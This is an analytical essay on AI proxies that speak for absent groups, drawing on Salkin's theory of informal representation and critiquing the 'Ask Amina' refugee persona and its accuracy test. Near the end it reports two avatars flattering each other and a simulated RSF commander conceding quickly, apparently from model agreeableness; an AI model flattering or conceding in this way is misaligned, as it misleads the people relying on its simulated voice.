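# AI systems that speak on behalf of people who are not in the room

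## Who speaks, for whom and before whom

An AI proxy is an AI system that presents views, interests or choices as those of absent people. Companies use proxies to test products on imagined customers, political campaigns use them to rehearse messages, and public bodies have begun to use them in planning. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can produce plausible replies in the voice of almost anyone a user describes. Political theorists debated what it takes to speak for others long before this software existed, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI proxies.

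Suppose a city transport authority wants to stop its night buses at one in the morning instead of five. The planning board meets in the afternoon, when many night bus riders are asleep. A planner enters the proposal into an AI system and asks what a night-shift worker would think. The reply appears on the wall screen: "I finish at three. Without the bus I pay for a taxi or sit in the canteen until six." A board member says night workers clearly won't accept the cut, and the minutes record an objection from shift workers.

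The city's night-shift workers are the represented group, the people whose views the program is supposed to state. They may never learn that the meeting happened. The program is the proxy, and the planner who questions it is the user. The transport authority is the convener, because it decided to use a proxy in its planning. The board members and anyone who later reads the minutes are the audience, and they may take the proxy's words as the group's. The developer chose the model and wrote its instructions. One party can have several of these roles, though the night-shift workers have only one. The planner is also part of the audience, and a city that builds its own tool is both convener and developer.

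The scene is invented, but at a workshop in March 2026, members of UITP, the international public transport association, described AI-generated passenger personas as an emerging tool for designing services and preparing bids. (A persona is a described character that a language model is told to speak as.) *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) reports a simulated referendum in which language models voted as residents of communities in Chicago and Houston on 27 transit packages, each combining a fare, a sales tax and a fee on drivers. The models' choices broadly matched what a conventional travel-demand model recommended, except that they were less favourable to taxes. Because the comparison was with another model rather than a vote by residents, it does not show what people in either city would have chosen.

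### Representation, authorization and accountability

To represent is to "make present again", according to the theorist Hanna Pitkin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from this definition, perhaps the plainest one. A representative makes the voices and opinions of absent people present where others decide. The entry adds that almost any account of representation must also deal with something being left out. In the transport scene, that might be the view of a night nurse who drives to work and would rather see the money go to street lighting. She is a night-shift worker too, but the reply on the screen did not include her view.

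Authorization is permission that a group gives in advance for someone to speak for it. A city councillor has it because the residents of her ward elected her. Booker T. Washington had no mandate of this kind in 1895, when he addressed Black and white Southerners in Atlanta and pledged white Southerners the "patient, sympathetic help of my race". In *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), the philosopher Wendy Salkin calls people who represent others without election or appointment informal political representatives. She uses Washington's speech as a central example.

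Accountability is the group's power to demand reasons from whoever speaks for it, and to correct, sanction or remove them. The encyclopedia credits the political scientist Jane Mansbridge with separating two often-confused meanings of the word, giving an account and facing a penalty. A councillor gives an account when she explains an unpopular vote to residents, and voters can penalize her at the next election. Justices of the US Supreme Court explain themselves in written opinions, but voters cannot remove them.

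Authorization and accountability both come in degrees, and Salkin notes that a representative can have one in full and lack the other. The proxy in the planning meeting has neither, because no night-shift worker agreed to it or has a way to ask why it said what it said.

Representatives also differ in what they are supposed to do once in the room. A delegate states the group's expressed wishes. Suppose a union branch sends a member to a conference with orders to reject a pay offer. She acts as a delegate if she votes against the offer even though she has come to think it is a good one. A trustee acts on his own judgement of the group's interests. Edmund Burke defended that role to the voters of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion.

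A developer can switch a language model between the roles of delegate and trustee by changing its instructions, and this can greatly change how it votes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same hundred invented American biographies. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well a yes or a no would serve that person over time, and voted for the option with the higher score. Average support for increasing immigration was 59% among the delegates and 92% among trustees that weighted long-term interests heavily. Because the voters were fictional, there is no true level of support to compare these figures with, but the experiment shows how far the instructions alone can move the answer. On contested questions, the trustee instructions moved it towards the position the models took when they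 had not been assigned a voter.

In the transit referendum, Yan and colleagues told each agent to vote for what best served its community's interests. This made the agents trustees rather than delegates, so the result is not a forecast of how residents themselves would vote.

### How an audience makes a representative

On the fourth day of the Montgomery bus boycott in December 1955, the city's mayor faced a delegation of Black residents and asked who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin Luther King. Salkin builds her theory on that moment in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021). She argues that people become informal representatives when and because an audience takes them to speak for a group. This "audience uptake" can happen whether or not the group has agreed.

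Salkin lists four signs of uptake: the audience attributes the speaker's statements to the group, regards the speaker as a credible source about it, relies on the speaker to learn what its members want, or invites the speaker to stand in for them. Not all four need to be present. At least three occurred within a few minutes at the planning meeting, when the planner invited the proxy to stand in, the board member relied on its reply, and that reply was attributed to shift workers in the minutes.

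An audience can be mistaken in treating someone as speaking for a group, and the mistake can still have effects. Salkin imagines Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica, whose white classmates turn to her when a seminar discusses growing up Black in the United States. They know where she comes from and are wrong to ask her, but they will still form beliefs about Black Americans from what she says. A speaker can also be treated as a group's representative without intending it. In *Speaking for Others* (Salkin 2024), a neighbour goes to a council meeting to complain purely on his own account, and the council members treat the complaint as the whole neighbourhood's.

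Salkin writes about people and organisations, not software. Applying her account of influence to a proxy still seems reasonable, because in her theory a speaker's influence comes from the audience, and the speaker need not intend it or be aware of it. But a program cannot have duties, so whatever the represented group is owed has to come from the people who built, chose or used the program.

If this is right, a label saying "simulation" may not stop a proxy from functioning as a representative. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a research prototype with digital twins, instructs its model to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI or a simulation. This guards against the mistaken belief that a human is replying. But the board member in the transport meeting knew he was looking at software and still drew a conclusion about night workers. A label works like a human speaker's disavowal ("I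 am speaking for only myself"), and Salkin holds that disavowal does not by itself end the speaker's role as representative, because the audience has to withdraw that role.

Salkin's 2021 article requires uptake to be sincere, meaning that the audience must really take the speaker to represent the group. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the mayor announced a settlement with three ministers whom he did not regard as the community's spokesmen. Salkin says his pretence was not uptake, though it made uptake by newspaper readers more likely. A board that treats an AI proxy's reply as a prompt for its own thinking, and then asks some night-shift workers, has not made the proxy a representative either. But sincerity in Salkin's sense is easy to satisfy, since it includes merely assuming that the speaker represents the group or taking it for granted. Her book *Speaking for Others* goes further,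 renaming uptake "audience conferral" and defining it by how the audience treats the speaker, so that the audience need not even have the concept of a representative.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) gave 19 students at a citizens' assembly in the United States a tool that transcribed their discussion of campus sustainability and generated personas of absent stakeholders, such as local shop owners. Although facilitators had explained the tool beforehand, one student said that the biographies helped to represent "a sort of real person that has a real problem". Another worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for bringing in diverse voices, and a facilitator suggested presenting the exercise openly as role play. These remarks come from a single assembly that did not compare different labels, so they cannot show how often people still take a persona to represent a real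 person after being told what it is. They do give reason to doubt that disclosure is enough to prevent this.

### Kinds of proxy

The night-shift worker on the screen is a persona for a group, so there is no particular person who could object that she never said that. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups made up of such personas. A campaign can generate hundreds or thousands of voters of different ages, regions and religions and question them all. A persona that fills in a survey in place of a person is called a synthetic respondent.

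A digital twin is a persona built from data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), market researchers gave a model each participant's tick-box and open-ended answers and told it to use them as evidence of behaviour, "not as a script to copy". The participants could check their twins' answers if someone showed them.

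A personal proxy speaks for its own user and takes instructions from them. On *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform for deliberation, an agent interviews its user, takes part in discussions while the user is away, and produces output that the user can inspect and correct. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a proposed legislature in which millions of such agents would debate and vote. A digital twin may run on the same software and interview transcript as a personal proxy, but it is controlled by someone other than the person it represents. For example, if a tenant sends an agent to a residents' meeting, that agent is a personal proxy, but if a landlord queries a model of the same tenant, that model is a digital twin.

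### How a model comes to speak as someone

The easiest method is for a developer to write a few lines about a character's age, job and circumstances and let the model fill in the rest from patterns in its training text. Yan and colleagues' simplest agents were given only a community to speak for, while a better-informed version also received local figures on income, household spending and reliance on transit.

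With retrieval, the developer stores material about the person or group, and for each question the program finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the developer chose to store. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation for testing AI interviewers, the program retrieves the five most relevant memories before each reply.

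A developer can give the model the person's own words from interviews, either whole or as retrieved passages. *InterviewSim* (2026) found that personas grounded in interviews did better on several measures than those based on a biography or the model's existing knowledge. The size of the improvement varied with the method and with who judged the result.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal parameters by training it further on example answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,362 survey questions and about 70,000 records of how particular subpopulations had answered to train a model to predict how a group's answers divide. These predictions show disagreement within the group, which a single simulated night-shift worker does not.

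### Accuracy, permission and who answers

A supplier that says its product "represents" night-shift workers may be making three separate claims: that the product is an accurate proxy for them, that it has permission to speak for them, and that someone will answer for what it says. Evidence for one claim is often offered as though it established the others.

Accuracy, or fidelity, is how closely what the proxy says matches what the group would say or choose. A proxy can be accurate without having permission to speak, just as a pollster who can predict a referendum to within a point has no right to cast the votes. A proxy can also have permission without being accurate, as when a personal proxy garbles its own user's opinion. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a technical check that lets third parties confirm that an AI agent has authority from its principal,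 the person on whose behalf it acts. Such a check can establish that permission exists and how far it extends, but not that any given sentence is what the principal thinks. It also requires a principal, and a city's night-shift workers have no membership list and nobody entitled to sign for them all. Salkin observes that informally represented groups are often in this position.

Answerability can fail even when a proxy is accurate and has permission to speak. Suppose the main union of night workers tests the transport authority's proxy in March, finds that it reflects its members well, and agrees to its use. In September the hospitals change their shift times and the workers' needs change, but the proxy keeps requesting a three o'clock bus. The union writes to the authority, which refers it to the developer. The developer replies that the authority controls how the tool is used, and neither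 corrects the proxy.

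## What is owed to people who are spoken for

To decide who should have answered the night workers' union, we first need to know what a representative owes the people it speaks for. Salkin gives a detailed account of this for unelected representatives of oppressed or marginalized groups. She starts with the case against letting them speak for others.

Salkin thinks the practice is worth defending because such groups often have no other voice. For example, few elected politicians in the US will question the rules on where registered sex offenders may live, because voters would punish them for it. An unelected advocate has no seat to lose and so can raise the subject. Salkin asks what such an advocate must do for the representation to be morally permissible.

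### The case against unelected representatives

Salkin sorts the objections into four kinds: procedural, epistemic, power and relational. The procedural objections are that the representative is neither authorized nor accountable. Malcolm X complained in 1963 that most of the Black spokesmen people heard on race had no Black following, and that white people had put them in that position. Such a spokesman is also hard to remove because, as Salkin points out, someone who was never elected can't be impeached.

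Epistemic objections concern mistakes about the group. A representative may be inaccurate, getting the group's interests or circumstances wrong. A representative may also be elitist, overlooking members whose lives are harder than their own. Ella Baker criticized the Southern Christian Leadership Conference for this because its leaders cared about voting and public accommodations while sharecroppers could barely afford a bus fare. A representative may also be homogenizing, giving the audience the impression that all members think alike.

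The power objections are about what happens because an audience listens to the speaker. Booker T. Washington's Atlanta speech is the main example. Georgia's governor introduced him as a representative of Black Americans. Washington then pledged his race's patience and told his listeners that the wisest Black Americans thought it "the extremest folly" to agitate for social equality. Later, two presidents sought his advice on race. In 1903 W. E. B. Du Bois described the white public's response to the speech: "If that is all you and your race ask, take it."

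Salkin calls this being concessive. It works by anchoring, because an audience that has heard a modest demand from a recognized spokesman measures later demands against it. A Black Southerner who then demanded the vote would seem to be asking for more than Black Southerners wanted. In her book, Salkin holds that a representative can make concessions for a group only with the group's authorization. On that view, unauthorized speakers cannot give up anyone's claims, but what they say can still make those claims harder to press. Washington also tried to gain control of newspapers and suppress dissent, which made it harder for other Black Americans to correct the impression he had given.

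Two more objections about power are that a representative may overcommit, making promises as if they bound the group, or be occlusive, drawing attention to themselves instead of the group. The book adds displacement, in which the representative takes the group's place. The journalist George Monbiot, for example, complained that world leaders saw the singer Bono as the representative of the poor and so did not invite the poor to speak.

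Relational objections arise when these problems combine. If a representative has great influence and faces no check, and the group has nobody else to rely on, its members are at the representative's mercy, a relationship Salkin calls inegalitarian. It becomes oppressive when the representative's carelessness or self-promotion adds to what the group already suffers. Marginalized people are already at the mercy of landlords, bosses and the state, but Salkin argues that one more such relationship still matters, because a spokesman's role is to correct for that vulnerability and it is especially bad for a supposed defender to become another oppressor.

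### Democracy within and justice without

Salkin answers the objections with two sets of duties. "Democracy within" covers how the representative treats the group, and rests on the principle that nobody should contribute to others' oppression. "Justice without" covers what the representative does in front of an audience, and is based on the principle that everyone should work to end oppression.

Democracy within begins with consultation, which Salkin judges by whether the representative tried their best to consult the people they speak for. The organizers of the Montgomery bus boycott could not ask each of the roughly 40,000 Black residents who rode the buses, so they met with ministers and civic leaders. On the first morning, King drove through the streets to see how many people were staying off the buses. If the people represented are out of reach, as prisoners often are, the representative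 should ask their friends, relatives or lawyers, or people who were once in the same situation. A language model is none of these, so questioning one would not count as consultation by Salkin's standard. Silence is poor evidence of agreement, because oppression also keeps people quiet.

The representative must also tell the group what they are doing and why, in advance if possible. They must welcome criticism and, according to the book, tolerate dissent. They should train possible replacements, even ones who may become rivals, so that the group does not depend on one person. When one of these duties is hard to fulfil, another becomes stricter. Someone who speaks for undocumented immigrants may be unable to find many of them beforehand, and so has a stronger duty to give them a safe way to complain afterwards.

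The duties of justice without are harder to list because they depend on the group and the audience. An advocate for homeless people may need to keep their whereabouts from the police. If hardly anyone knows that a group exists, its advocate should at least make its existence known. Washington's case shows why Salkin needs both sets of duties. Even if Washington had consulted widely before giving the same speech, Du Bois would still have had grounds to object to what it conceded.

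### When the duties conflict

In December 1955 King met Montgomery's mayor and the bus company behind closed doors. The talks failed, but Salkin imagines that they had produced a good seating arrangement, which the city would accept only if King agreed on the spot. King then could not both take the offer back to the riders, as democracy within requires, and secure it, as justice without requires.

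Salkin holds that democracy within the group should normally take priority, even if the deal is lost. Oppressed people have the same claim as anyone else to be treated as equals, she argues, and a representative who sets that claim aside for their benefit is managing them. The opposing view is that oppression is so serious that ending it justifies any means. Salkin does not claim to settle the dispute. Many riders may have preferred getting the seats to being consulted, but King could have learned this only by asking them, perhaps before the meeting.

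She allows three exceptions. One is an emergency in which the group relies on this representative alone and needs rescue from something like violence or death. The representative must seek the group's approval promptly afterwards. Another is when the group has other representatives or can reach the audience itself, so less depends on any one speaker.

The remaining exception is the group's own endorsement, which can come before or after the representative acts. In Montgomery, people showed their endorsement by leaving the buses nearly empty, and thousands stood outside a full church to hear the speeches over loudspeakers. Salkin says this far exceeds what endorsement requires. An endorsed representative has more discretion and can dismiss some complaints that would otherwise need an answer. They may also make commitments for the group, though only rarely binding ones. The extent of these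 powers depends on what the group agreed to. Later approval does not show that earlier critics were wrong to object.

A convener can seldom justify using an AI proxy by claiming an emergency. A board revising a bus timetable, for example, can wait a week while someone visits a hospital canteen at night to talk to the workers there. The other two exceptions are more likely to apply. A proxy that a union has endorsed, or that speaks alongside an active union, poses less danger than one that is alone in speaking for night workers.

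These duties are owed to groups that are oppressed or marginalized. A proxy can misdescribe buyers of luxury cars, but those buyers have plenty of other ways to be heard. Night-shift workers include well-paid doctors and cleaners on insecure contracts, and the convener owes more care when the proxy speaks for the cleaners.

### How the objections apply to an AI proxy

The lack of authorization is worse when the other side chooses the spokesman, which is what Malcolm X objected to. In the planning meeting, the authority that wants to cut the buses also selects the workers' spokesman and can switch it off. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a personal proxy. In the legislature that AI Frontiers describes, the agent learns its user's preferences and could ask the user to vote directly on the issues they care about most.

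Unelected representatives do face some informal accountability. In *Self-Authorized Representatives*, the political scientist Laura Montanaro (2008) thinks that people who appoint themselves can be democratic representatives if they respond to the needs of people whom existing institutions serve badly and give those people real input into their decisions. Her example is also Bono, who said of the Africans he claimed to represent, "They haven't asked me to represent them." Someone who meets the needs without giving the input is a trustee. Someone who gives input to people who are already powerful adds to their advantage, and someone who does neither has failed as a representative.

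By this standard, a proxy that rightly asks for a three o'clock bus is at best a trustee if no night worker has had a say. Montanaro accepts that a trustee may be better than no representation, but the checks she relies on are weak when the representative is a program. Self-appointed representatives gain authority gradually, through members, donors and public agreement, and can lose it the same way. A program has no reputation to protect, and its vendor has one to protect mainly among customers such as transport authorities. Montanaro observes that poor people are unlikely to pay membership dues and often cannot escape their situation, so their main recourse is to speak up. Speaking up works only if the representative listens and responds.

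A program is easier to correct than a person in one way, since it has no pride or career invested in its past statements. A developer could rewrite the night worker's instructions in an afternoon, but this helps the workers only if they can make the developer do it.

The objection that a representative is inaccurate may be weaker for an AI proxy, because a convener can ask it the same question a thousand times and compare its replies with what real workers say, which no human spokesman would tolerate. Elitism remains a concern even though a program belongs to no social class. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined reward models, the programs that score possible replies while a language model is being trained. Most gave lower scores to texts in African American Language than to texts in White Mainstream English, although results on one of the two datasets were mixed. They also gave higher scores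 to mainstream English replies when the prompt was in African American Language. A proxy trained with such scores could favour more privileged speakers without anyone intending it.

Adding more text from the group is only a partial remedy. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in training data, warns that collecting such text without the community's consent can threaten privacy and spread misrepresentations. It also cites research in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so people may want a system to understand how they speak but not imitate them.

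AI systems can worsen the tendency to portray members of a group as all alike. *Unequal Voices* (2025) compared the topics of stories that language models wrote about different groups, and found some cases where queer characters got a narrower range. The concern is that such stories keep returning to a character's identity and marginalization, while characters from dominant groups get the full variety of human life. A night-worker persona might likewise talk only about tiredness and buses. The study examined stories rather than policy views, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a planning meeting.

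When one model speaks for many groups, a mistaken assumption in the model can affect all of them at once, a problem that human representatives rarely have. Salkin sees an advantage in a group having any number of unelected representatives, since they can compete and contradict one another. But if the transport authority creates personas for night workers, taxi drivers and residents who want quiet streets, all on the same model, their disagreement looks like a debate between three groups even when all three share the same mistake. Buying a second product does not help if it runs on the same model. In the trustee experiment by Fulay and colleagues, votes on contested questions moved towards the model's own default position, which gives some reason to take this problem seriously.

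An AI proxy can be at least as ready to make concessions as a human one. If a planner asks a persona representing night workers whether an hourly bus would be enough, and it replies that it could accept a single bus at three, the board may treat one bus as the workers' opening position. Booker T. Washington spoke in public, where W. E. B. Du Bois could answer him, but the night workers may never see the transcript in which the persona made concessions on their behalf.

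Overcommitting matters a great deal for an agent that can vote or sign, but less for a persona, since few boards would think that a simulated worker can bind real ones. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues for keeping language models well away from formal democratic decisions, partly because some of the democratic process is valuable apart from its results. But it also argues that models can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people seek information and hold leaders to account.

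The complaint that a spokesman displaces the people he speaks for also applies to AI proxies, and the problem is probably worse with them. Bono could attend only a limited number of summits, while a proxy is available for every meeting at little cost. The complaint that a spokesman seeks attention for himself does not apply, because a program gains nothing from fame.

The relational objection now applies to the authority that controls the program, since that authority might dominate night workers even though the program does not. Salkin worried that a defender could turn into another oppressor, but here the supposed defender belongs from the start to the party that wants the cut.

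### Alcoff's objection and some replies

An AI system that speaks for night-shift workers has never worked a night shift. In her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. By then, some feminists had come to regard speaking for others, even for other women, as arrogant and illegitimate.

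Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what their words mean and how listeners receive them, and that nobody can step outside their position. She also argues that when privileged people have spoken for less privileged ones, they have often reinforced the oppression they were describing. She still rejects a general rule that people should speak only for themselves, because it can mean abandoning people who need support, and because what someone says about their own life also affects how others are seen. She proposes asking in each case why the speaker wants to speak, how their position shapes what they say, whether they remain accountable for it, and what effects their words have.

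The results in *Rejected Dialects* suggest that models have a default social position, which is harder to notice because no person visibly occupies it. This is evidence against one defence of AI proxies, that a model has no social position and so nothing distorts what it says. In *Can the Subaltern Speak?*, the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak criticizes a similar pretence in Western theory, that of a subject with "no geo-political determinations".

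A better reply comes from Salkin's discussion of representatives who are not members of the group. She gives weight to the fact that members usually know more about their group, but she lists situations in which an outsider may be acceptable or even preferable: when a forum excludes members, when the audience would unfairly discount what they say, when speaking would burden or endanger them, or when they ask for an outsider. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, she gives the example of undocumented Americans, who risk deportation if they identify themselves. A proxy could state their concerns without exposing anyone, as long as the data behind it do not identify them.

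A proxy can also spare people from having to speak for their group when they don't want to. The writer Ta-Nehisi Coates said "I didn't ask for a crown" about being treated as a spokesman for Black America. Salkin argues that audiences wrong people when they impose this role on them without good reason. As far as anyone knows, a program cannot be wronged in this way, so the objection does not apply to it. But while individuals are spared the role, the group may be worse off if the audience stops listening to members who do want to speak.

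When a proxy is built from interviews, someone chooses whom to interview, what to ask and which passages the model sees, so Alcoff's questions apply to that person. The objection that such a proxy merely passes on the group's own words has some force, especially if the interviewees agreed to that use.

Salkin sets a stricter condition for groups whose oppressors once justified their rule by claiming that the group could not govern itself. The presumption is that outsiders should not speak for such a group without deferring to its members. An outsider can overcome this presumption only by having the group's authorization and being in active conversation with it. A model trained on old interviews does not meet this condition, because it is not in conversation with anyone in the group.

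### Who can bear the duties

Salkin's theory might seem to allow an AI proxy to have duties. In her account, people who become representatives against their will have duties because they have the power to influence an audience, and a proxy can have that power too. Current models can also follow norms such as admitting when they know little about a group. If having a duty only means being subject to a standard that one's behaviour can meet or fail to meet, a proxy can have duties.

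But owing something to someone involves more than this. Salkin usually excuses representatives who do not know their position. Once they find out, they can accept or disown the role, and they can find the people they misdescribed. The night-worker persona can produce an apology, but it cannot visit the depot or restore a bus. If it is dismissed, it loses nothing that would matter to the workers. Even someone who thinks that AI systems can have obligations should hesitate to assign these obligations to the proxy, because the union would be no better off and the people around the proxy would have an excuse for not meeting them.

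The best argument for placing these duties on the developer is that only the developer can correct a fault in the model everywhere at once. *Data Caricatures* holds that better representation in the training data does not release a model's creators from their obligation to take in the culturally relevant context. Salkin argues that human representatives who raise expectations by volunteering have stronger duties, and that those who accept personal benefits from the role are in a weaker position to refuse its burdens. A company that sells "the voice of night workers" does both. But a developer cannot know every group that someone will ask a general-purpose model to imitate, let alone consult them all.

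The argument for relying on the convener is that it decides to hear from a proxy and usually controls what happens next. It knows which group's interests are at stake and can often reach the group's members. It is also usually part of the audience, and Salkin's book gives audiences duties too. An audience may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has concluded that they plausibly know enough, that they are willing, that the group has authorized them or would do so, and that no unanswered presumption stands against treating them this way. Willingness means little for a program, but a transport board would still have trouble showing that night workers would authorize a spokesman chosen by the authority. The objection to relying on the convener is that it may prefer not to hear the group's answer.

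The user knows best what the proxy said. The planner wrote the question, saw the reply and knew whether a colleague was about to mistake it for a survey. Since Salkin ties blame to what a representative knows or should know, we have good reason to expect care from the planner. But a junior planner may have no budget for consultation and no authority to delay the vote, and it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for the whole arrangement.

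The convener therefore seems the right party to carry most of the duties of democracy within, because consulting a particular group and being open to its criticism require contact with that group. The developer should disclose what the proxy is based on and fix the faults that only the developer can fix. The user should make clear that the proxy's replies are simulated when reporting them, and should pass on signs of error. How to turn this division of duties into contracts and legal liability is a separate matter.

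"Justice without" is harder to assign, because it requires someone to use the platform for the group's benefit, and nobody in the transport case has that job. The authority wants to save money, the developer wants to keep its customer, and the planner works for the authority. The authority could consult carefully and publish every transcript without becoming the workers' advocate. If night workers are owed an advocate, the authority would have to give control of the proxy to someone on their side, such as their union, or pay for an independent person to argue their case.

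## Deciding whether an AI should stand in, and with whose permission

Giving the union control of a proxy makes sense only if the night workers need one, and they may not. The transport authority should first find out whether it can ask the workers themselves. If it can't, it should look for someone they have chosen who can answer. If neither is possible, it has to judge whether a proxy would be better than silence. If it would, the authority then has to work out who could permit it. The order matters because a proxy is often the cheapest option, and a planner who starts with it may never look at the others.

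### Asking the people themselves

Aid agencies have better reasons than most conveners for not asking people directly. In the United Nations University (UNU) working paper *Does the United Nations need agents?*, Albrecht (2025) points out that surveys and focus groups are slow and expensive and miss people in remote places. Refugees may answer less candidly when the interviewer seems to control their food supply, and the interpreters are often untrained. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, interviewing people was dangerous.

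Poor interpreting and guarded answers are weak reasons to use an AI persona, because one built from existing surveys would repeat the interpreters' mistakes and miss whatever respondents held back. They are reasons to ask more carefully, for example by training refugees to interview one another. Danger and urgency are stronger reasons to use a persona, but they seldom apply to decisions about a bus timetable.

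Asking need not mean a full survey either. Suppose a fifth of night workers hold some view that the planner has not thought of. If she talks to ten of them picked at random, she has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of meeting at least one who could tell her about it. Picking people at random is difficult during a night shift, and people in one hospital canteen will resemble each other, but almost any public body could still manage ten conversations.

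### Someone they chose

When people are out of reach, a union, a tenants' association or a refugee-led organisation may be able to answer for them. Such groups have faults too; a union, for example, may speak mainly for staff on permanent contracts, and its officers may not have worked a night shift for years. But members of these organisations can at least complain to their representatives and replace them.

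Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur, in western Sudan, review and approve any persona of a refugee from there. But if an agency can reach such an organisation for approval, it can also ask the organisation for its opinion. Still, approval takes a few meetings, while questions from donors and aid workers may arrive every day, and an organisation run by volunteers might prefer to have a proxy under its own control answer the routine ones. That would be a good reason to use a proxy, provided that the organisation, not the agency, makes the choice.

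### How Ask Amina works

Albrecht's paper describes the best-documented attempt to build a proxy for refugees. One persona, Amina, is a fictional middle-aged woman in Metche, an overcrowded camp in eastern Chad that mostly houses Masalit people who fled Darfur. A second, Abdalla, is a fictional young commander in the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group that many of these refugees were escaping. The team presented both at a workshop in May 2025 and put them on a public website, where visitors could talk to their video avatars.

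The team gave each persona its own store of documents to retrieve from. Amina's included surveys, reports and articles by UN agencies, charities and research organisations. The stores also held literature, folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among Sudanese people living abroad. A language model from OpenAI uses the retrieved passages to write a plausible reply for a woman of Amina's age and situation, and HeyGen, a commercial avatar service, turns the reply into speech.

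Albrecht says the documents were chosen by an "anthropologist agent", software meant to gather and organise material about a people much as a fieldworker would. SCTY's *Ask Amina* (2025), an account by someone who attended the workshop, disputes this, describing the personas as talking avatars with "no goals, no planning, no memory" and saying that nothing had gathered Amina's material autonomously. The documents represent some people better than others, regardless of who or what chose them. Albrecht notes that internet access in the region is very limited and that combatants have destroyed telephone networks in Darfur. Much of the online material therefore comes from nearby towns and from Sudanese people abroad, and a woman in Metche without a phone contributes little to it.

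### What 16 out of 20 shows

To test Amina, the team asked it 20 questions from four sources that were not in its document store. Four questions came from a nutrition survey, three from a report on food aid, eight from a Norwegian Refugee Council page about the war and five from a UN refugee agency (UNHCR) report on new arrivals. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among the real refugees. Amina got 16 right, or 80%. These are the four it missed:

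| Question | What the survey found | Amina's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anaemia? | Over 80% did | No diagnosis, though many in the camp were at risk |
| Have you had a measles vaccination? | 96.4% had | Not sure, because the records were missing |
| Have you received an education? | 77% of women had not | Yes, some schooling in Sudan |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54% of households said no | Yes, before the family fled |

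The last two errors both make Amina's family better educated than most. This may be because educated people write more of the text that models learn from, but two answers are too few to tell.

The surveys may also explain some of the mismatch. The nutrition survey and the food aid report date from 2021, but in 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the Amina avatar tells a reporter that she fled Sudan in June 2023. Both sources therefore describe people who arrived before the violence that Amina is supposed to have escaped. Amina correctly answered four of the seven questions based on these two sources, and 12 of the 13 based on more recent ones.

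Twenty questions are too few to estimate Amina's accuracy precisely. A score of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 58% to 92%, so Amina could be wrong as often as about two times in five or as rarely as about once in 12. This range comes from the Wilson method, a common way to find the plausible values of *p*, the share of all such questions that Amina would answer correctly. The method keeps every *p* for which the observed score of 0.80 lies within 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20), which is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.58 and about 0.06 when *p* is 0.92. In both cases, 0.80 is about 1.96 standard errors from *p*.

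Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the questions as independent. Two were about whether most of the refugees were women and children, and three were about reliance on food aid, so knowing one fact could earn several points.

Someone who knew nothing about Chad could have beaten Amina on the 12 yes-or-no questions by always answering yes, which would have got ten right to Amina's eight. Amina got all eight of the other questions right, but partly because the marking was lenient. When the team asked which of four dangers Amina had met on the journey, it named three. The team marked this as correct because one of the three, physical assault, was the danger that refugees had reported most often.

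Nearly all the questions were about facts, such as whether a household had borrowed money or had school-aged children. Two were about why people had fled and why their relatives could not join them. Only two called for a judgement, and neither had a real opinion to compare with Amina's. The answer key for the question about the biggest challenge facing children in the camp was that 83% of them had no access to school, which doesn't show that parents worry more about school than about food or medicine. The key for the question about how good the available protection and education assistance was came from the Norwegian Refugee Council's own statement that most refugees lacked what they needed.

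The test had no questions about what refugees wanted, such as whether they would rather receive cash or grain. An aid worker can look up a vaccination rate, but preferences are hard to find in a report. Albrecht calls the test preliminary and warns that the answers might change if someone repeated it. But he also concludes that personas "can be accurate in representing real person voices", which a test of almost entirely factual questions cannot support.

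The team did not score Abdalla. In a practice negotiation over aid convoys, Abdalla said that the RSF was "committed to protecting civilians" and soon accepted joint inspections with neutral observers. When the team had the two avatars talk to each other, Abdalla praised Amina's priorities, and Amina found it encouraging to see "someone in his position advocating for these changes". Albrecht sees surprising points of agreement, but a simpler explanation is that both avatars run on language models that tend to be agreeable. A negotiator who practised only with Abdalla might be badly prepared for a real commander.

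### Is a proxy better than no data?

Albrecht defends personas by asking what would happen without them. If an agency can run a survey, he wants personas to supplement it, for instance by helping staff draft the questionnaire. If it can't, he suggests that answers from a persona may be better than no data.

This argument works only if there is enough information to build a good persona but not enough to make the decision. In Chad the team had dozens of documents. An aid worker could have read them, or asked a language model for a summary with references, and would have seen how old each figure was. Amina adds a first-person voice, which contains no new information, and answers to questions that the documents do not cover. Those answers could be valuable, but they are the ones the team did not test. In a place with no data at all, a developer would have nothing local to build a persona from.

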